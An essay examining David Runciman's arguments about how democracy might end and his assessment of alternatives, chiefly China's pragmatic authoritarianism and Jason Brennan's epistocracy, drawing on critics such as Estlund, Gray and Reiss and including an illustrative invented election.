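# David Runciman on epistocracy, technocracy and other alternatives to democracy

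## Why Runciman asks what could replace democracy

David Runciman is a British historian of political ideas. He was professor of politics at Cambridge until 2024, when he resigned to work full-time on his podcast, *Past Present Future*, and he is still an honorary professor there. He has written more than a hundred pieces for the London Review of Books. Donald Trump's election in 2016 prompted him to ask whether democracy could end and what might come after it.

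In *How Democracy Ends*, Runciman (2018) judged Trump's presidency strange but survivable, and thought the popular comparison with the 1930s was a distraction. He argued that Western societies are too rich, too old and too networked to repeat that decade, and that they remember it too well. People who watch for tanks in the streets may therefore miss other kinds of failure. Elections, parliaments, courts and newspapers could all keep working as designed and still not deliver what citizens need from them. He partly blamed political scientists, who have mostly studied how democracy takes hold and so picture its failure as "backsliding", the same process in reverse. His own interest was in countries where people trust the institutions so completely that they no longer notice when the institutions stop working.

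### The midlife crisis

Runciman compares this condition to a midlife crisis. A miserable middle-aged man who buys a motorbike on impulse may kill himself on it, but more often he rides it a few times, leaves it parked in the street and is still miserable. American democracy is the man and Trump is the motorbike. Runciman admits that the comparison is a bit of a joke, but it has a serious point. Soon after the book came out, he told the writer Andy Fitch that established democracies feel trapped because their story has gone well. He said success can be harder to escape than failure, because people want something different but are afraid to let go of what has served them.

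Runciman argues that three things separate the present trouble from earlier crises: political violence has moved to the fringes, the prospect of catastrophe now tends to paralyse people where it once galvanised them, and citizens depend on information technology that they neither control nor understand. In a 2018 interview in The Economist, *The death of democracy and birth of an unknown beast*, he added that climate change and global financial risk are too big and remote for one person to affect, while the daily experience of crisis has become more private than it was during the wars of the last century, which everyone went through together.

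Runciman expects any ending to be slow. When Francis Wilkinson, an editorial writer at Bloomberg Opinion, asked him in May 2018 for a historical parallel, he chose 1848. Most major Western countries took the better part of a century from then to reach universal suffrage, and the unwinding might take as long. In his review of the book, *In a Frozen Crouch* (London Review of Books, 2018), the historian Colin Kidd picked out what that might look like. In what Runciman calls "zombie democracy", voters believe they are setting policy because they keep voting in referendums, but politicians choose the questions and then decide what the answers meant. The likely worst case resembles Japan after its economic miracle stalled, or Greece after its debt crisis. Both are elderly societies where people fear a disaster that never quite arrives.

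Runciman's case against a return to the 1930s relies heavily on age. *How democracy ends*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a listener who heard him lecture on his book, sets out the reasoning: fascist leaders needed large numbers of angry young men, and the median age in most Western countries has risen by more than ten years in a century. The listener had doubts, because states have always collapsed eventually and the calm since 1945 is a short period to generalise from. Armies also still recruit mainly young working-class men, so an ageing population changes armies least.

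Runciman's book defines democracy, at minimum, as a system in which the losers of an election accept that they have lost, and he counted fifty-seven American presidential elections in which they had. After the book came out, Trump did not accept his defeat in the 2020 election, and in January 2021 his supporters stormed the Capitol. Power still changed hands on schedule, which fits Runciman's prediction that the institutions would hold, but violence came much closer to the centre of politics than he had expected.

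### A package coming apart

Runciman's image of democracy in midlife depends on when he thinks democracy began. Representative government goes back to the eighteenth century and liberalism further, but he told Fitch that what people now mean by democracy, a combination of legitimate elections, strong parties, free expression and established rights, has existed only for roughly his own lifetime and his parents'. In Europe it also required a truce between democratic politics and capitalism, which held for sixty years after the Second World War, or perhaps only thirty. He often argues with slightly younger people who take the 1990s as the way the world ought to be, whereas he thinks the decade was a freak.

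In the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Is the world becoming less democratic?*, a podcast discussion recorded just after the 2024 American election, Runciman described a package of elections, parties, mass media, a free press, the rule of law, a welfare state and an administrative state that fitted together tightly for two or three decades at the end of the twentieth century. The parts still exist but no longer fit together. For instance, today's media do not suit parties built for an earlier kind of media, and people who can voice a frustration the moment they feel it find it hard to wait several years for an election. He said that being able to complain in real time about what politicians do on your behalf is a democratic good, even as it weakens the institutions.

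He also said that the tide of democracy is going out, rejecting the comforting view that democracy advances in waves and is only between two of them. The host had opened by saying that, according to Economist Intelligence, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.3 billion in 2023. Another guest, the political scientist Kristin Michelitch, was more cautious. She said that whether things are getting better or worse depends on which indicator one picks from the detailed country data that researchers now collect.

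Runciman's most recent statement is a conversation with Mark Leonard of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, released on 8 May 2026 as *Rethinking democracy* on Mark Leonard's World in 30 Minutes. ECFR's page for it summarises his familiar position that democracy is not disappearing, but the model that worked for the past fifty years no longer fits an older population, rising inequality and new technology.

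Runciman's diagnosis has barely changed in eight years. He still doesn't expect democracy to end on a single day, and he still treats the late twentieth century as an exception. But his attitude to repair has shifted. His 2018 book described democracy as "in pieces" but not yet beyond mending, though he was already telling Fitch that the complete package might be neither recoverable nor needed. In 2024 he said flatly that the task is not to put democracy back together.

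His use of the word "democracy" has loosened too. He told Wilkinson in 2018 that politics would become both more local and more global, more populist and more technocratic, and that everyone would go on calling the result democracy until the idea had almost no meaning left. In the Bennett Institute for Public Policy discussion he made much the same forecast, that the world would grow both more and less democratic, but now counted part of the change as real democracy. He expects elected national governments to be squeezed and decisions to move to remote and unaccountable bodies. He also expects people to demand, and get, more power to push back against whoever is trying to control them, which he called the fundamental democratic value. On this view, elections are necessary to democracy but far from sufficient. The broader definition lets him see things that a count of elections would miss,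 but it is less precise, because it is much harder to tell whether people have, on balance, lost the power to push back than whether a loser has refused to accept an election result.

### Results, respect and changing course

If democracy can no longer hold its combination of benefits together, it makes sense to ask what made that combination possible and whether another system could provide it. Runciman does not number his tests, but he repeatedly compares systems by whether they deliver results, give people respect, and can change course when they are wrong.

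Runciman takes the pairing of results and respect from Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist whose 1992 book *The End of History and the Last Man* declared liberal democracy the model towards which all of humankind was heading. He set out his reading of Fukuyama in The Wall Street Journal's *China's Challenge to Democracy* (2018), an essay adapted from his book. Fukuyama thought democracy had won because it made most people better off and, by giving everyone a say, gave each of them what he called "recognition", a term he took from Hegel for a person's standing in the eyes of others. The Soviet regimes were poor and oppressive, so they lost on both counts. Runciman notes that "dignity" appears 118 times in Fukuyama's book, slightly more than "peace" and "prosperity" combined.

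Runciman calls this combination "results plus respect", and each part supports the other. Democracies spread their material benefits haphazardly, so at any given moment many people feel left out. The system survives only if the people who are losing think it worth persevering until the next election. A vote that counts and the chance to throw the government out give them a reason to. Prosperity also supports respect, because voters who are doing tolerably well have less reason to turn on each other.

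Runciman thinks democracy's two halves, respect and results, are now separating. Democracies have traditionally shown respect by extending the vote, first to poorer men, then to women, then to excluded minorities. Nearly every adult now has it, at least in theory, and he told Wilkinson that the franchise "can't get much bigger or much younger". People who want more recognition have to look for it elsewhere, and he sees identity politics and much of what happens on social networks as that search. To get results, politicians increasingly rely on bankers, scientists, doctors and software engineers to solve problems that voters cannot judge. Solving a problem is better than leaving it, he told Wilkinson, but waiting for experts to hand down the answer is undignified, so relying on them reduces respect and people come to resent them.

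Both halves of this diagnosis are open to challenge. Fitch pointed out that the United States still keeps many of its own citizens from voting, so democracy there might still have room to grow by extending the vote. Runciman agreed that Americans could recover some of what they had lost, but he did not think more of the same would cure a middle-aged democracy. A reviewer of *How Democracy Ends*, quoted on the review site Book Marks, criticised the idea of respect itself. On this view, democracy's chief strength is legitimacy, a government's accepted right to rule. Life in a democracy often feels undignified, but it is hard to call a government illegitimate when your friends and neighbours elected it. Legitimacy of this kind does not require the electorate to keep growing, so if it is what holds democracies together, reaching universal suffrage harms them much less than Runciman supposes.

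Runciman thinks democracy's clearest advantage is its ability to change course. Voters are fickle and governments keep changing direction, which makes long-term planning difficult, but a democracy can drop a failed policy or leader without bringing down the whole system. A regime that justifies itself by growth alone has little to fall back on when growth stops. He told Fitch more generally that democracies leave the future open and never treat a question as settled, whereas rule by a chosen group of experts commits a society to the problems those experts were chosen to solve.

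Runciman treats democracies' ability to change as an advantage, yet in the same interviews he repeatedly complains that they cannot change, a tension he partly acknowledges. Someone brought from the late 1980s to the present, he said, would find nearly everything different except the way people do politics. Both claims can be true, because democracies are good at replacing governments but have lately been bad at reforming the institutions through which people choose them. If those institutions no longer fit, being able to vote out the government every few years is a smaller advantage than it seems.

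### Why Churchill's answer is not enough

Anyone who asks about alternatives to democracy usually hears Winston Churchill's remark that it is the worst form of government except for all the others that have been tried. Runciman notes that Churchill said this in 1947, and asks whether there has really been nothing better to try since. The comparison depends on which alternatives are included and who is making it. Runciman calls Churchill half right because democracy is still the least bad option for many people but not for everyone. In his view, a poor country that needs rapid growth may reasonably consider democracy the riskier choice.

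He also worries about what such confidence does to voters. In his London Review of Books essay "Is this how democracy ends?" (1 December 2016), he argued that people voted for Trump partly because they did not believe him, and trusted the system to protect them from the man they were using to shake it up. He also told The Economist that many people have an unthinking faith that democracy can survive anything, and that this faith makes democracy vulnerable. Open Forum's *How democracy ends*, a review of the book, quotes his conclusion that mature Western democracy is "over the hill", but also his view that there are "no better alternatives around" for now.

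Runciman examines three alternatives to democracy. Pragmatic authoritarianism is non-democratic rule justified by practical results and national standing rather than by ideology. The main example is China, with its record of cutting poverty. Epistocracy gives more political power to people with more political knowledge, and its best-known recent advocate is the American philosopher Jason Brennan. Liberated technology is Runciman's name for a future in which digital technology takes over or eliminates much of what democratic politics now does, which might leave voters with only some of what democracy gives them today.

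In *How democracy dies*, the philosopher John Gray (2018) accepted Runciman's starting point but disagreed with his list of alternatives. He called Runciman's observation that democracy is "no longer the only game in town" the most important political fact of the time, and added that when Churchill was writing, the alternatives were Nazism, just defeated, and Stalin's Soviet Union. But he thought Runciman had dismissed a serious alternative in illiberal democracy. Viktor Orbán, then prime minister of Hungary, called himself an illiberal democrat, and Runciman treats that kind of rule as a parody of democracy rather than a replacement for it. Gray found this odd in a historian of ideas, because people have conflated liberalism and democracy only in the last few decades. Rousseau imagined a democracy with very little liberalism in it, and liberals from John Stuart Mill onwards worked hard to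 reconcile the two. Gray warned that if Trump won a second term, as he did in 2024, his administration might try to make the courts subservient to the president while elections continued.

Runciman leaves out illiberal democracy because he is looking for something that could replace democracy, and leaders like Orbán claim to be practising democracy. That is a fair reason, but the omission fits poorly with his argument that democracy is likely to fail while its institutions still look intact. Elected strongmen who keep holding elections but weaken the courts are an obvious way for that to happen.

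Gray goes further and denies that democracy has any special claim. He argues that every modern state, including Russia and China, depends on majority consent and earns it by promising a better future. Even the Saudi monarchy has to show that it is delivering. If he is right, respect no longer counts in the comparison, only results. But it is hard to know when consent has gone. In Gray's account, people stop believing the promise and the regime then collapses or turns into something else, whereas a democratic government can find out by losing an election.

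## Pragmatic authoritarianism and the Chinese example

Pragmatic authoritarianism is the only one of Runciman's three alternatives that already governs a large country, so it is the easiest to check against the facts. He argued for taking it seriously in an April 2018 essay in The Wall Street Journal. He argues that the Cold War was a contest between two bitterly opposed worldviews, whereas China's present rulers want much the same things as Western governments, growth and widespread prosperity, and have learned from the twentieth century like everyone else. They also offer results plus respect, the pairing Runciman took from Fukuyama, but the respect goes to the nation rather than the individual citizen.

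A democracy respects citizens individually by giving each of them a vote and a voice, whereas Chinese citizens share in the respect their government demands for China as it asserts itself. Runciman sums this up as "Make China great again!" A review of his book in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Reading Room* quotes the contrast as one between democracy's "personal dignity plus collective benefits" and the authoritarian promise of "personal benefits plus collective dignity". The benefits are personal because China's rulers can steer the gains from growth so that hundreds of millions of people notice them in their own lives, while democracies spread theirs more haphazardly.

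Runciman says that collective dignity leaves people out too. National pride partly compensates Han Chinese, the majority group, for censorship and arbitrary power, but it does nothing for Tibetans or the Muslim Uighurs of Xinjiang. That seems to me a fault in the offer itself, not just in how China has carried it out.

A state can give a vote to someone who rejects its idea of the nation, but it cannot give that person national pride.

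Runciman also credits China with planning for the long term. He points to its investment in transport and industry, to "new cities that spring up seemingly from nowhere", and to solar power, where he says China doubled its capacity in 2016, something no other country could have done in a year. He says China can do this because its officials need not worry about the democratic dignity of anyone who stands in the way. But planning well takes more than building fast, and a government that can put up a city without asking anyone can also build more housing than people want to buy. *中国发布丨国家统计局* (2026), on the state news site 中国网, gives official figures showing that in the first nine months of 2026, investment in property fell 20.6% from a year earlier and the floor area of new homes sold fell 13.2%.

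### The comparison with India

Runciman supports his claim that China delivers results mainly by comparing it with India, a democracy of similar size. In 2018 he wrote that people in China lived nearly a decade longer on average and that GDP per head was four times higher. He put the poverty rate well below 10% in China and at around 20% in India.

The income gap has since widened. According to *India vs China*, a comparison of World Bank data as of June 2026, GDP per head is $13,303 in China, nearly five times India's $2,695. The gap in life expectancy is now less than six years, with 78.0 years in China and 72.2 in India.

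Runciman's figure of "nearly a decade" for the gap between Chinese and Indian life expectancy looks high even for when he wrote. The World Bank's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for China* and *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for India* imply a gap of about seven years in 2019. The gap grew to almost eleven years in 2021, when the pandemic cut Indian life expectancy to 67.3 while the Chinese figure held at 78.1. India's life expectancy has since risen above its pre-pandemic level, and China's has barely changed from 2019. The Chinese National Health Commission's *China targets average life expectancy of 80 by 2030* (2026) gives a higher figure for China than the World Bank does, at 79.25 for 2025.

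Runciman dates China's progress from the 1980s, but according to the World Bank, life expectancy there had already risen from 57 in 1970 to 64 in 1980. Much of the improvement came before the growth he credits to the pragmatists.

India's record on poverty looks different depending on the poverty line used. The Week's *Extreme poverty in India down to 5.3 pc in 2022-23 World Bank* (2025) reports that at the World Bank's line of $3 a day, India's extreme poverty rate fell from 27.1% in 2011–12 to 5.3% in 2022–23. The number of people below that line fell from about 340 million to 75 million. But Data For India's *The World Bank's estimates of poverty in India* points out that the Bank's $4.20 line better suits a country at India's income level, and 24% of Indians fell below it in 2022. By the standard for richer countries such as China, more than 80% would count as poor.

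China is still well ahead, though by less on life expectancy. Comparing two countries cannot show that authoritarian rule caused the difference, but Runciman's argument requires only that a government can deliver results on this scale without elections, and the figures still support that. They give less support to his suggestion that democracy is often the riskier choice for a poor country, because India held elections throughout and still cut extreme poverty by four-fifths in about a decade.

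### Who would choose it

Runciman expects the Chinese model to appeal most in parts of Africa and Asia where very fast growth is both possible and badly needed. Citizens of Western democracies would have to give up their power to "throw the scoundrels out", and in 2018 he found it very hard to imagine them agreeing. He notes that Soviet communism had vocal supporters in the West to the end, but almost nobody there campaigns for the Chinese system. Western voters had been tempted by authoritarian promises only when the rights at risk were those of other people, who supposedly "don't belong".

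Runciman thinks Trump borrowed the Chinese offer in 2016. Trump promised collective dignity to the white majority, along with jobs, triple the growth rate and protection for everyone's welfare benefits, but he lacked the pragmatism. Runciman thought he was too impulsive and too constrained by checks and balances to deliver much, and called him a familiar kind of democratic huckster. Runciman told Fitch in the Los Angeles Review of Books that his first thought about the 2016 election was "This is not how democracy ends."

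In Runciman's account, Orbán took his inspiration from Vladimir Putin, not Beijing. He put scapegoating and conspiracy theories well ahead of practical results, and Hungary kept holding elections, though they often gave voters no real choice. Runciman classes such movements as "populist distortions of democracy, not alternatives to it", because they keep democracy's language and elections but offer no workable rival system of government.

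Hungarian voters tested this in April 2026. *Hungary election* (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026) reports that Orbán, in office since 2010, conceded defeat after Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 138 of the 199 seats. Tisza took 53% of the vote on a record turnout of 79.5%, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). The result supports Runciman's classification, since Hungarians removed Orbán by voting and nobody in China can remove Xi Jinping that way, but it fits less well with his remark about empty choices.

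The United States is a harder case for Runciman. In 2018 he wrote that Western voters had not endorsed anyone who threatened their democratic rights. In 2024 Americans re-elected Donald Trump, who had refused to accept his defeat in 2020. Many of Trump's supporters surely saw no threat to their own rights, but Runciman had expected voters to guard their power to dismiss a president.

In a Kellogg Institute interview recorded after Orbán's defeat, the political scientist Dan Slater groups Orbán, Trump and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, as examples of right-wing authoritarianism united by a kind of chauvinism, and treats Putin as a different case. Slater groups leaders by what they believe, while Runciman cares whether they offer a replacement for democracy, so both descriptions can fit the same leader. If Slater is right about Modi, though, India becomes a less clear example of what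 democracy can do.

Runciman returned to these leaders in October 2025 in "Confronting the Strongmen", the last conversation in Past Present Future's *Fixing Democracy* series. He and the historian Ayse Zarakol discussed where strongman politics came from, how unusual it is historically, and whether democracy can resist it. Their examples included Trump, Orbán, Modi and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, all of whom won power through elections.

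### Slower growth and a ruler for life

Runciman's main objection to the Chinese model is that its legitimacy depends on rapid growth. Nationalism is a risky substitute because it makes international conflict more likely. He also thinks the Chinese may be tempted to seek a political voice of their own, which they have never had.

China's growth has slowed from an official rate of close to 7% when Runciman was writing. It was 4.3% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.5% in the third, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Li (2026) notes in *China’s GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year* that the government had already lowered its target for the year to around 4.5% to 5%. Total fixed investment, which drove the boom Runciman admired, fell by 7.2% in the first nine months of 2026.

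Yet the benefits have continued. The same official figures show that real disposable income per head rose 4.4%, and faster in the countryside than in the cities, which fits Runciman's point that China's rulers make sure growth is widely felt. Output in high-tech manufacturing rose 14.3%. A government that depends on good economic news has a motive to flatter its statistics, but taken at face value they show a slowdown rather than the kind of failure he had in mind, so his prediction about legitimacy remains untested.

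The best recent case for the model is Jennifer Lind's *Autocracy 2.0* (2025), which argues that "smart authoritarianism" allowed China's economy to grow while the party kept draconian control over society. If she is right, Runciman was correct to treat China as a serious rival and perhaps too quick to assume that growth and control would come into conflict. In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a review of her book, Bequelin (2026) asks whether the two are compatible. He notes that dictatorships have usually done badly for their people, with restrictions and corruption holding back their economies.

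Minxin Pei, a scholar of Chinese politics, makes the case against. In March 2026 he argued on the podcast Democracy Paradox that "dictatorships do well when they do not have a genuine dictator", and that China now has one. According to the Kellogg Institute's summary of the episode, Xi consolidated power through purges, a revival of ideology and wider social control, moving the country from authoritarianism back toward totalitarianism.

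Pei's argument is a stronger objection to Runciman's than the growth figures are. Runciman mentioned in 2018 that Xi had become "leader for life", but gave this little weight. Pragmatism means dropping policies that fail, which is harder when they belong to a leader nobody can remove. If ideology has also returned, "pragmatic" describes China in the reform decades better than China today, and much of the record that made the model attractive dates from those decades. However, incomes have kept rising since Xi became party leader in 2012. Pei may be right about China's direction even though the economic costs have not yet appeared.

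Runciman's essay may also leave out a source of support for the Chinese regime. *Bruce Dickson on 'the Party and the People'*, The China Project's interview with the political scientist, describes Chinese rule as combining repression with responsiveness: officials react to what people want, often through informal channels, but people cannot hold them to account. Such a regime can still offer responsiveness when growth slows. This falls far short of personal dignity, because citizens depend on officials choosing to listen.

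### Who watches whom

In 2018 Runciman described China's monitoring of its citizens through social networks as an attempt to resist the pull of democratic dignity, and doubted that the strain was sustainable. By late 2024 he was readier to explain why it had worked. In the Bennett Institute for Public Policy discussion, the host asked what he had concluded about surveillance from leading a Cambridge project on technology and democracy. Runciman played down targeted advertising, which he thinks people mostly resist, and was more worried about an imbalance in who does the watching.

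Runciman said the digital revolution gave citizens more information about the powerful and the powerful more information about citizens. Early optimists expected the first effect to be stronger, and around the turn of the century many people thought the Chinese political system could not survive the internet. In his account, it survived by employing millions of people to monitor everyone else. He thinks autocrats have a stronger incentive to use the technology, not a special mastery of it. Governments and corporations pay people to watch, while each citizen has little reason to scrutinise a ministry and would need many others to do the same for it to matter. He called this an arms race that citizens are losing and admitted he had no answer.

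This makes the Chinese system look more durable than it did in his 2018 essay, where the wish for a political voice was one of the main pressures on it. A state that spots discontent early can suppress it or buy it off before it spreads. But while surveillance explains how a government keeps power, it doesn't show that people accept the government's right to rule, or make the model more attractive to Western voters.

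The incentives Runciman describes also exist outside China. He was talking about democratic citizens too, whose governments and technology companies now know far more about them than they know in return. This fits poorly with his prediction, in the same conversation, that people will gain more power to push back against those who try to control them. People may well find it easier to complain, but it is much less clear that complaining gives them any control over those collecting the data. In a democracy, they can at least vote for a government that promises to collect less.

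## Giving more power to people who know more

No country has adopted epistocracy as Jason Brennan now proposes it, so unlike the Chinese model, it has no record to check. Brennan's argument in *Against Democracy* (2016) depends instead on evidence about voters and a claim about what they owe each other.

### Brennan's case

Brennan told Burrus and Powell, hosts of the libertarian podcast Free Thoughts, that citizens come in three types. About half of Americans are "hobbits", who care little about politics and give opinions that change ten minutes later. Most of the rest are "hooligans", who follow politics closely but accept only the information that suits their side. "Vulcans" weigh evidence calmly and change their minds when they should, and there are hardly any of them.

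Brennan says uninformed voters tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes don't cancel out. If they chose at random, informed voters would decide the result. Uninformed people's policy preferences differ from those of informed people even after researchers control for income, race and sex. Politicians offer what this electorate wants, so voters' ignorance also affects which candidates reach the ballot.

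The philosopher Julian Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, doubts that the evidence is so damning. He quotes Brennan's figures for the 2000 presidential election, when fewer than half of Americans knew that Al Gore supported abortion rights more strongly than George W. Bush did. But a voter who cares mainly about taxes can choose sensibly without knowing that. Reiss also cites research on the five presidential elections from 1972 to 1988, which found that about 75% of voters picked the candidate they would have picked with full information. The remaining quarter is still easily enough to change a result.

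Brennan's moral argument starts from juries. In *Against Democracy*, a National Interest essay with the same title as his book, he imagines jurors who convict a man of murder by tossing a coin, or because they dislike his skin colour, or because they believe a conspiracy theory. Anyone would demand a retrial. Voters, like jurors, impose their decisions on people who cannot refuse them, including children and foreigners, so Brennan thinks citizens also have a right to a competent electorate. He values democracy only for its results. He writes that governments are "like hammers, not poems", and that people should switch to a better hammer if they find one.

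He proposes several ways to give more power to people who know more. Restricted suffrage would give the vote only to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. Plural voting would let everyone vote but give extra votes to those who pass. An epistocratic veto would keep universal suffrage and an elected legislature but let a qualified body block its laws. A board of economic advisers, for instance, could strike down tariffs.

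The most elaborate proposal is what Brennan calls enlightened preference voting. Everyone votes and takes a short quiz, and statisticians use the answers to estimate what a demographically identical public would want if it were fully informed.

The quiz would ask simple questions, such as who the vice president is or which party controls Congress. Powell objected that people would memorise the answers, which would weaken the link between knowing such facts and understanding politics. Brennan agreed, but expected that many people wouldn't bother to memorise them, and said he was looking for an improvement, even if it was imperfect.

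### What makes you boss?

The philosopher David Estlund, a critic of epistocracy, coined the word in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), from the Greek for knowledge. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some citizens are better at finding them. But he denies that this gives those citizens authority over everyone else, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone else as long as Catholicism was true.

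Estlund thinks the most formidable version of epistocracy is the one proposed by the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill wanted nearly everyone to have a vote and the educated to have several, partly to stop the most numerous class from legislating in its own interest. *Epistocracy and Public Interests* notes that Mill would have denied the vote to people who lacked basic literacy or arithmetic. His scheme gives extra weight to knowledge while keeping the benefit of many people thinking together, which Aristotle had used as an argument against rule by a wise few.

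Estlund answers that a better-educated population may well govern itself better, but this does not mean that the educated part of a population governs better than the whole. Educated people may have other traits that cancel out the benefits of education. They might, for example, be more racist. Choosing a representative sample of educated people could correct for race, class and gender, but nobody can correct for a trait that nobody has thought of. Estlund suggests, as an example, that educated people might turn out to be more sexually frustrated and govern like puritans.

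His argument requires only that people could reasonably suspect such a trait exists, because he holds that political power needs a justification all reasonable people could accept. He thinks the history of privileged electorates makes that suspicion reasonable.

In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan replied that the fallacy lies in treating expertise as a sufficient reason to hold power. He claims instead that incompetence is a reason to withhold it, just as a court can dismiss a bad juror without making anyone else king. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* he accepts that epistocracy also seems to fail Estlund's standard of acceptability, but argues that it is still less unjust than universal suffrage. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan says the standard would rule out democracy as well.

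Brennan's reversal helps him less than it appears to, because excluding the incompetent still requires someone to decide who they are, and Estlund thinks reasonable people can dispute that ranking of citizens. Equal voting needs no ranking, which gives it an advantage even if Mulligan is right that some reasonable people would object to it too. Estlund aims only to show that superior wisdom cannot justify unequal votes, not to defend equal ones.

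### An invented election

An invented example shows how much can depend on the method. Suppose 1,000 people, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, vote on a policy and take a knowledge test.

| Group | Pass the test | Of these, in favour | Fail the test | Of these, in favour | Counted in favour if all share the informed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (600) | 100 | 70 | 500 | 200 | 420 |
| B (400) | 200 | 60 | 200 | 40 | 120 |
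| Everyone (1,000) | 300 | 130 | 700 | 240 | 540 |

With equal votes the policy gets 370 out of 1,000, or 37%, and fails. Under restricted suffrage it gets 130 out of 300, or 43%, and still fails. Plural voting produces a percentage between those two, however many extra votes the informed receive.

Enlightened preference voting gives a different result. In A, 70% of those who passed are in favour, so statisticians apply that percentage to the whole group and count 420 supporters. In B the figure is 30%, which gives 120. The total is 540, so the policy passes with 54%.

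The adjustment weights each group by its true size, which stops the better-scoring group from taking over. Members of B pass the test three times as often, so they make up two-thirds of those who pass but only two-fifths of the voters. If only those who passed could vote, B would have control. Brennan told Burrus and Powell that real tests would produce similar gaps. On a basic quiz, he said, a middle-aged white man with a high income scores 2.5 to 3 times as high as a young Black woman with a low income. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan argues that some forms of epistocracy avoid this objection altogether.

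But 630 people voted against the policy and lost to 370. They could accept every number in the table and still object. Of the 500 members of A who failed the test, 300 opposed the policy, but the calculation counts only 150 opponents among them. It assumes that people who failed would agree with those who passed if they knew the same facts. That may be wrong if, for example, the 100 who passed work in an industry that the policy would help, and know more about politics because they work there.

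This is the same problem as Estlund's unknown trait, but in a statistical model. Ingham and Wiens make the point more generally in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that choosing voters by their observed competence often introduces selection bias.

The result is also fragile. Each informed member of A now represents six people, so if seven of the 70 supporters changed their minds, support would fall to 49.8% and the policy would lose. Dividing the voters by age or region instead might change the outcome too. Brennan would publish the data so that any statistician could repeat the calculation. The losers could then check the arithmetic, but not whether the assumption behind it was true.

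### Runciman's objections

Runciman takes epistocracy seriously because he began to hear it from people around him. He told Fitch that at the time of the Brexit vote, people in Cambridge astonished him by doubting whether everyone should have an equal say. Some people still prefer better rulers to more democracy. The writer Richard Hanania, who has renounced the MAGA movement, argues for government by better elites in his book *Kakistocracy*, which he discussed with Fung and Richer in *Terms of Engagement*.

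Runciman's main objection is that epistocracy, unlike democracy, commits a society to one future. When an unexpected problem arises, the experts in charge may be the wrong ones, who give "perfectly plausible answers for the wrong questions". Even the right experts are sometimes mistaken. People also change their minds about a planned future as they begin to live in it, and a democracy can respond to that. In *How Democracy Ends* he argues that democracy's randomness makes a society less likely to get stuck with a really bad idea, because something always comes along to disrupt whoever is in charge.

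He also thinks that Mill's scheme belonged to its time. Mill was writing before mass democracy, when most people had no vote, and he expected voting power to become more equal as education spread. Extra votes for the educated were a step towards that equality. Today everyone has an equal vote, so the same scheme would take power away from people who already have it. Runciman expects this to add another toxic conflict to democracies that already have plenty.

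Runciman doubts that epistocracy could last, and expects it to slide into technocracy. The political scientist Chris Bickerton explains the term as skill plus power, and traces its modern sense to the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon, who wanted to take power from politicians and give it to engineers. For Runciman, epistocracy promises rule by the wise, who can judge where a society ought to go, whereas engineers know how to keep the existing machine running.

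Runciman's example in the book is Greece in November 2011, when a cabinet led by an economist replaced the elected government during the debt crisis. Economists could say what the financial system needed, but that did not settle whether Greeks should want to preserve it. Technical skill is easier to test than wisdom, so a society that tries to give power to the wise is likely to give it to engineers instead. Runciman calls this "a dead end once you've already experienced democracy".

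Brennan has answers to some of this. In The National Interest he says that any reasonable epistocracy would spread power widely and keep all the usual checks and balances, and that no modern epistocrat wants philosopher-kings. He also separates epistocracy from technocracy, which he describes as experts managing citizens through large schemes of social engineering. He points out that many democrats favour technocracy and that an epistocrat can oppose it.

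These replies deal fairly well with the charge that epistocracy commits itself to one future. Plural voting or a basic knowledge test would keep regular elections, so voters could still throw out a failing government. Neither system involves choosing specialists, so there is no risk of choosing the wrong ones. However, people who know little about politics may be the first to notice that a policy is ruining their town, and their votes would count for less. That is a drawback, but a much smaller one than locking a society into one plan.

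The veto is easier to criticize, because a board of economists with power to block laws would apply the economics of the day to problems its members had not foreseen. But democracies already accept something similar. Brookings' *Rise of the Libertarian technocrats*, a critical review of Brennan's book, points out that he calls the Supreme Court a kind of epistocratic council. It adds that he doesn't answer the difficult question of how to make ordinary voters trust such bodies.

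Runciman's point about taking votes away applies to every proposal except the veto. Plural voting lets everyone keep a vote, but it makes each single vote a smaller share of the total. Brennan would tell the losers not to mind, because nobody feels like a second-class citizen for lacking a plumber's licence and people could learn to think of voting in the same way. But Brennan is arguing about how people should feel, while Runciman is predicting how they will feel. If Runciman is right that the respect that comes with a vote helps keep losers loyal to the system, their anger would be a practical problem even if it were unreasonable.

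Epistocracy is most likely to slide into technocracy under enlightened preference voting, the form designed to be fairest. Somebody has to choose the questions, the demographic groups and the statistical model, and the invented election shows that these choices can reverse a result. The people making these choices would be engineers in Runciman's sense, and few voters could follow their work.

### Doubts about experts and incumbents

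Reiss denies that superior political judgement exists, which is a more basic objection than any of Runciman's. Brennan compares good political judges to pilots and surgeons, but Reiss replies that a pilot and her passengers agree on the goal and the pilot knows how to reach it. In politics people want several things that conflict, such as freedom and equality, and experts often don't know which policies would produce them. Free trade between England and Portugal may raise total output while ruining English winemakers and Portuguese sheep farmers. Economists can estimate the gains and losses, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether the gains are worth it.

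Reiss also cites Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political forecasting, which collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. The predictions were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. Brennan complains that Tetlock asked hard questions and that his "laypeople" were Berkeley undergraduates. Reiss thinks the second complaint helps his own case, because the students were clever and well educated and lacked only specialist knowledge, which turned out to add little. That is a fair reply about specialists, but it doesn't show that someone who cannot name the party in government judges as well as someone who can.

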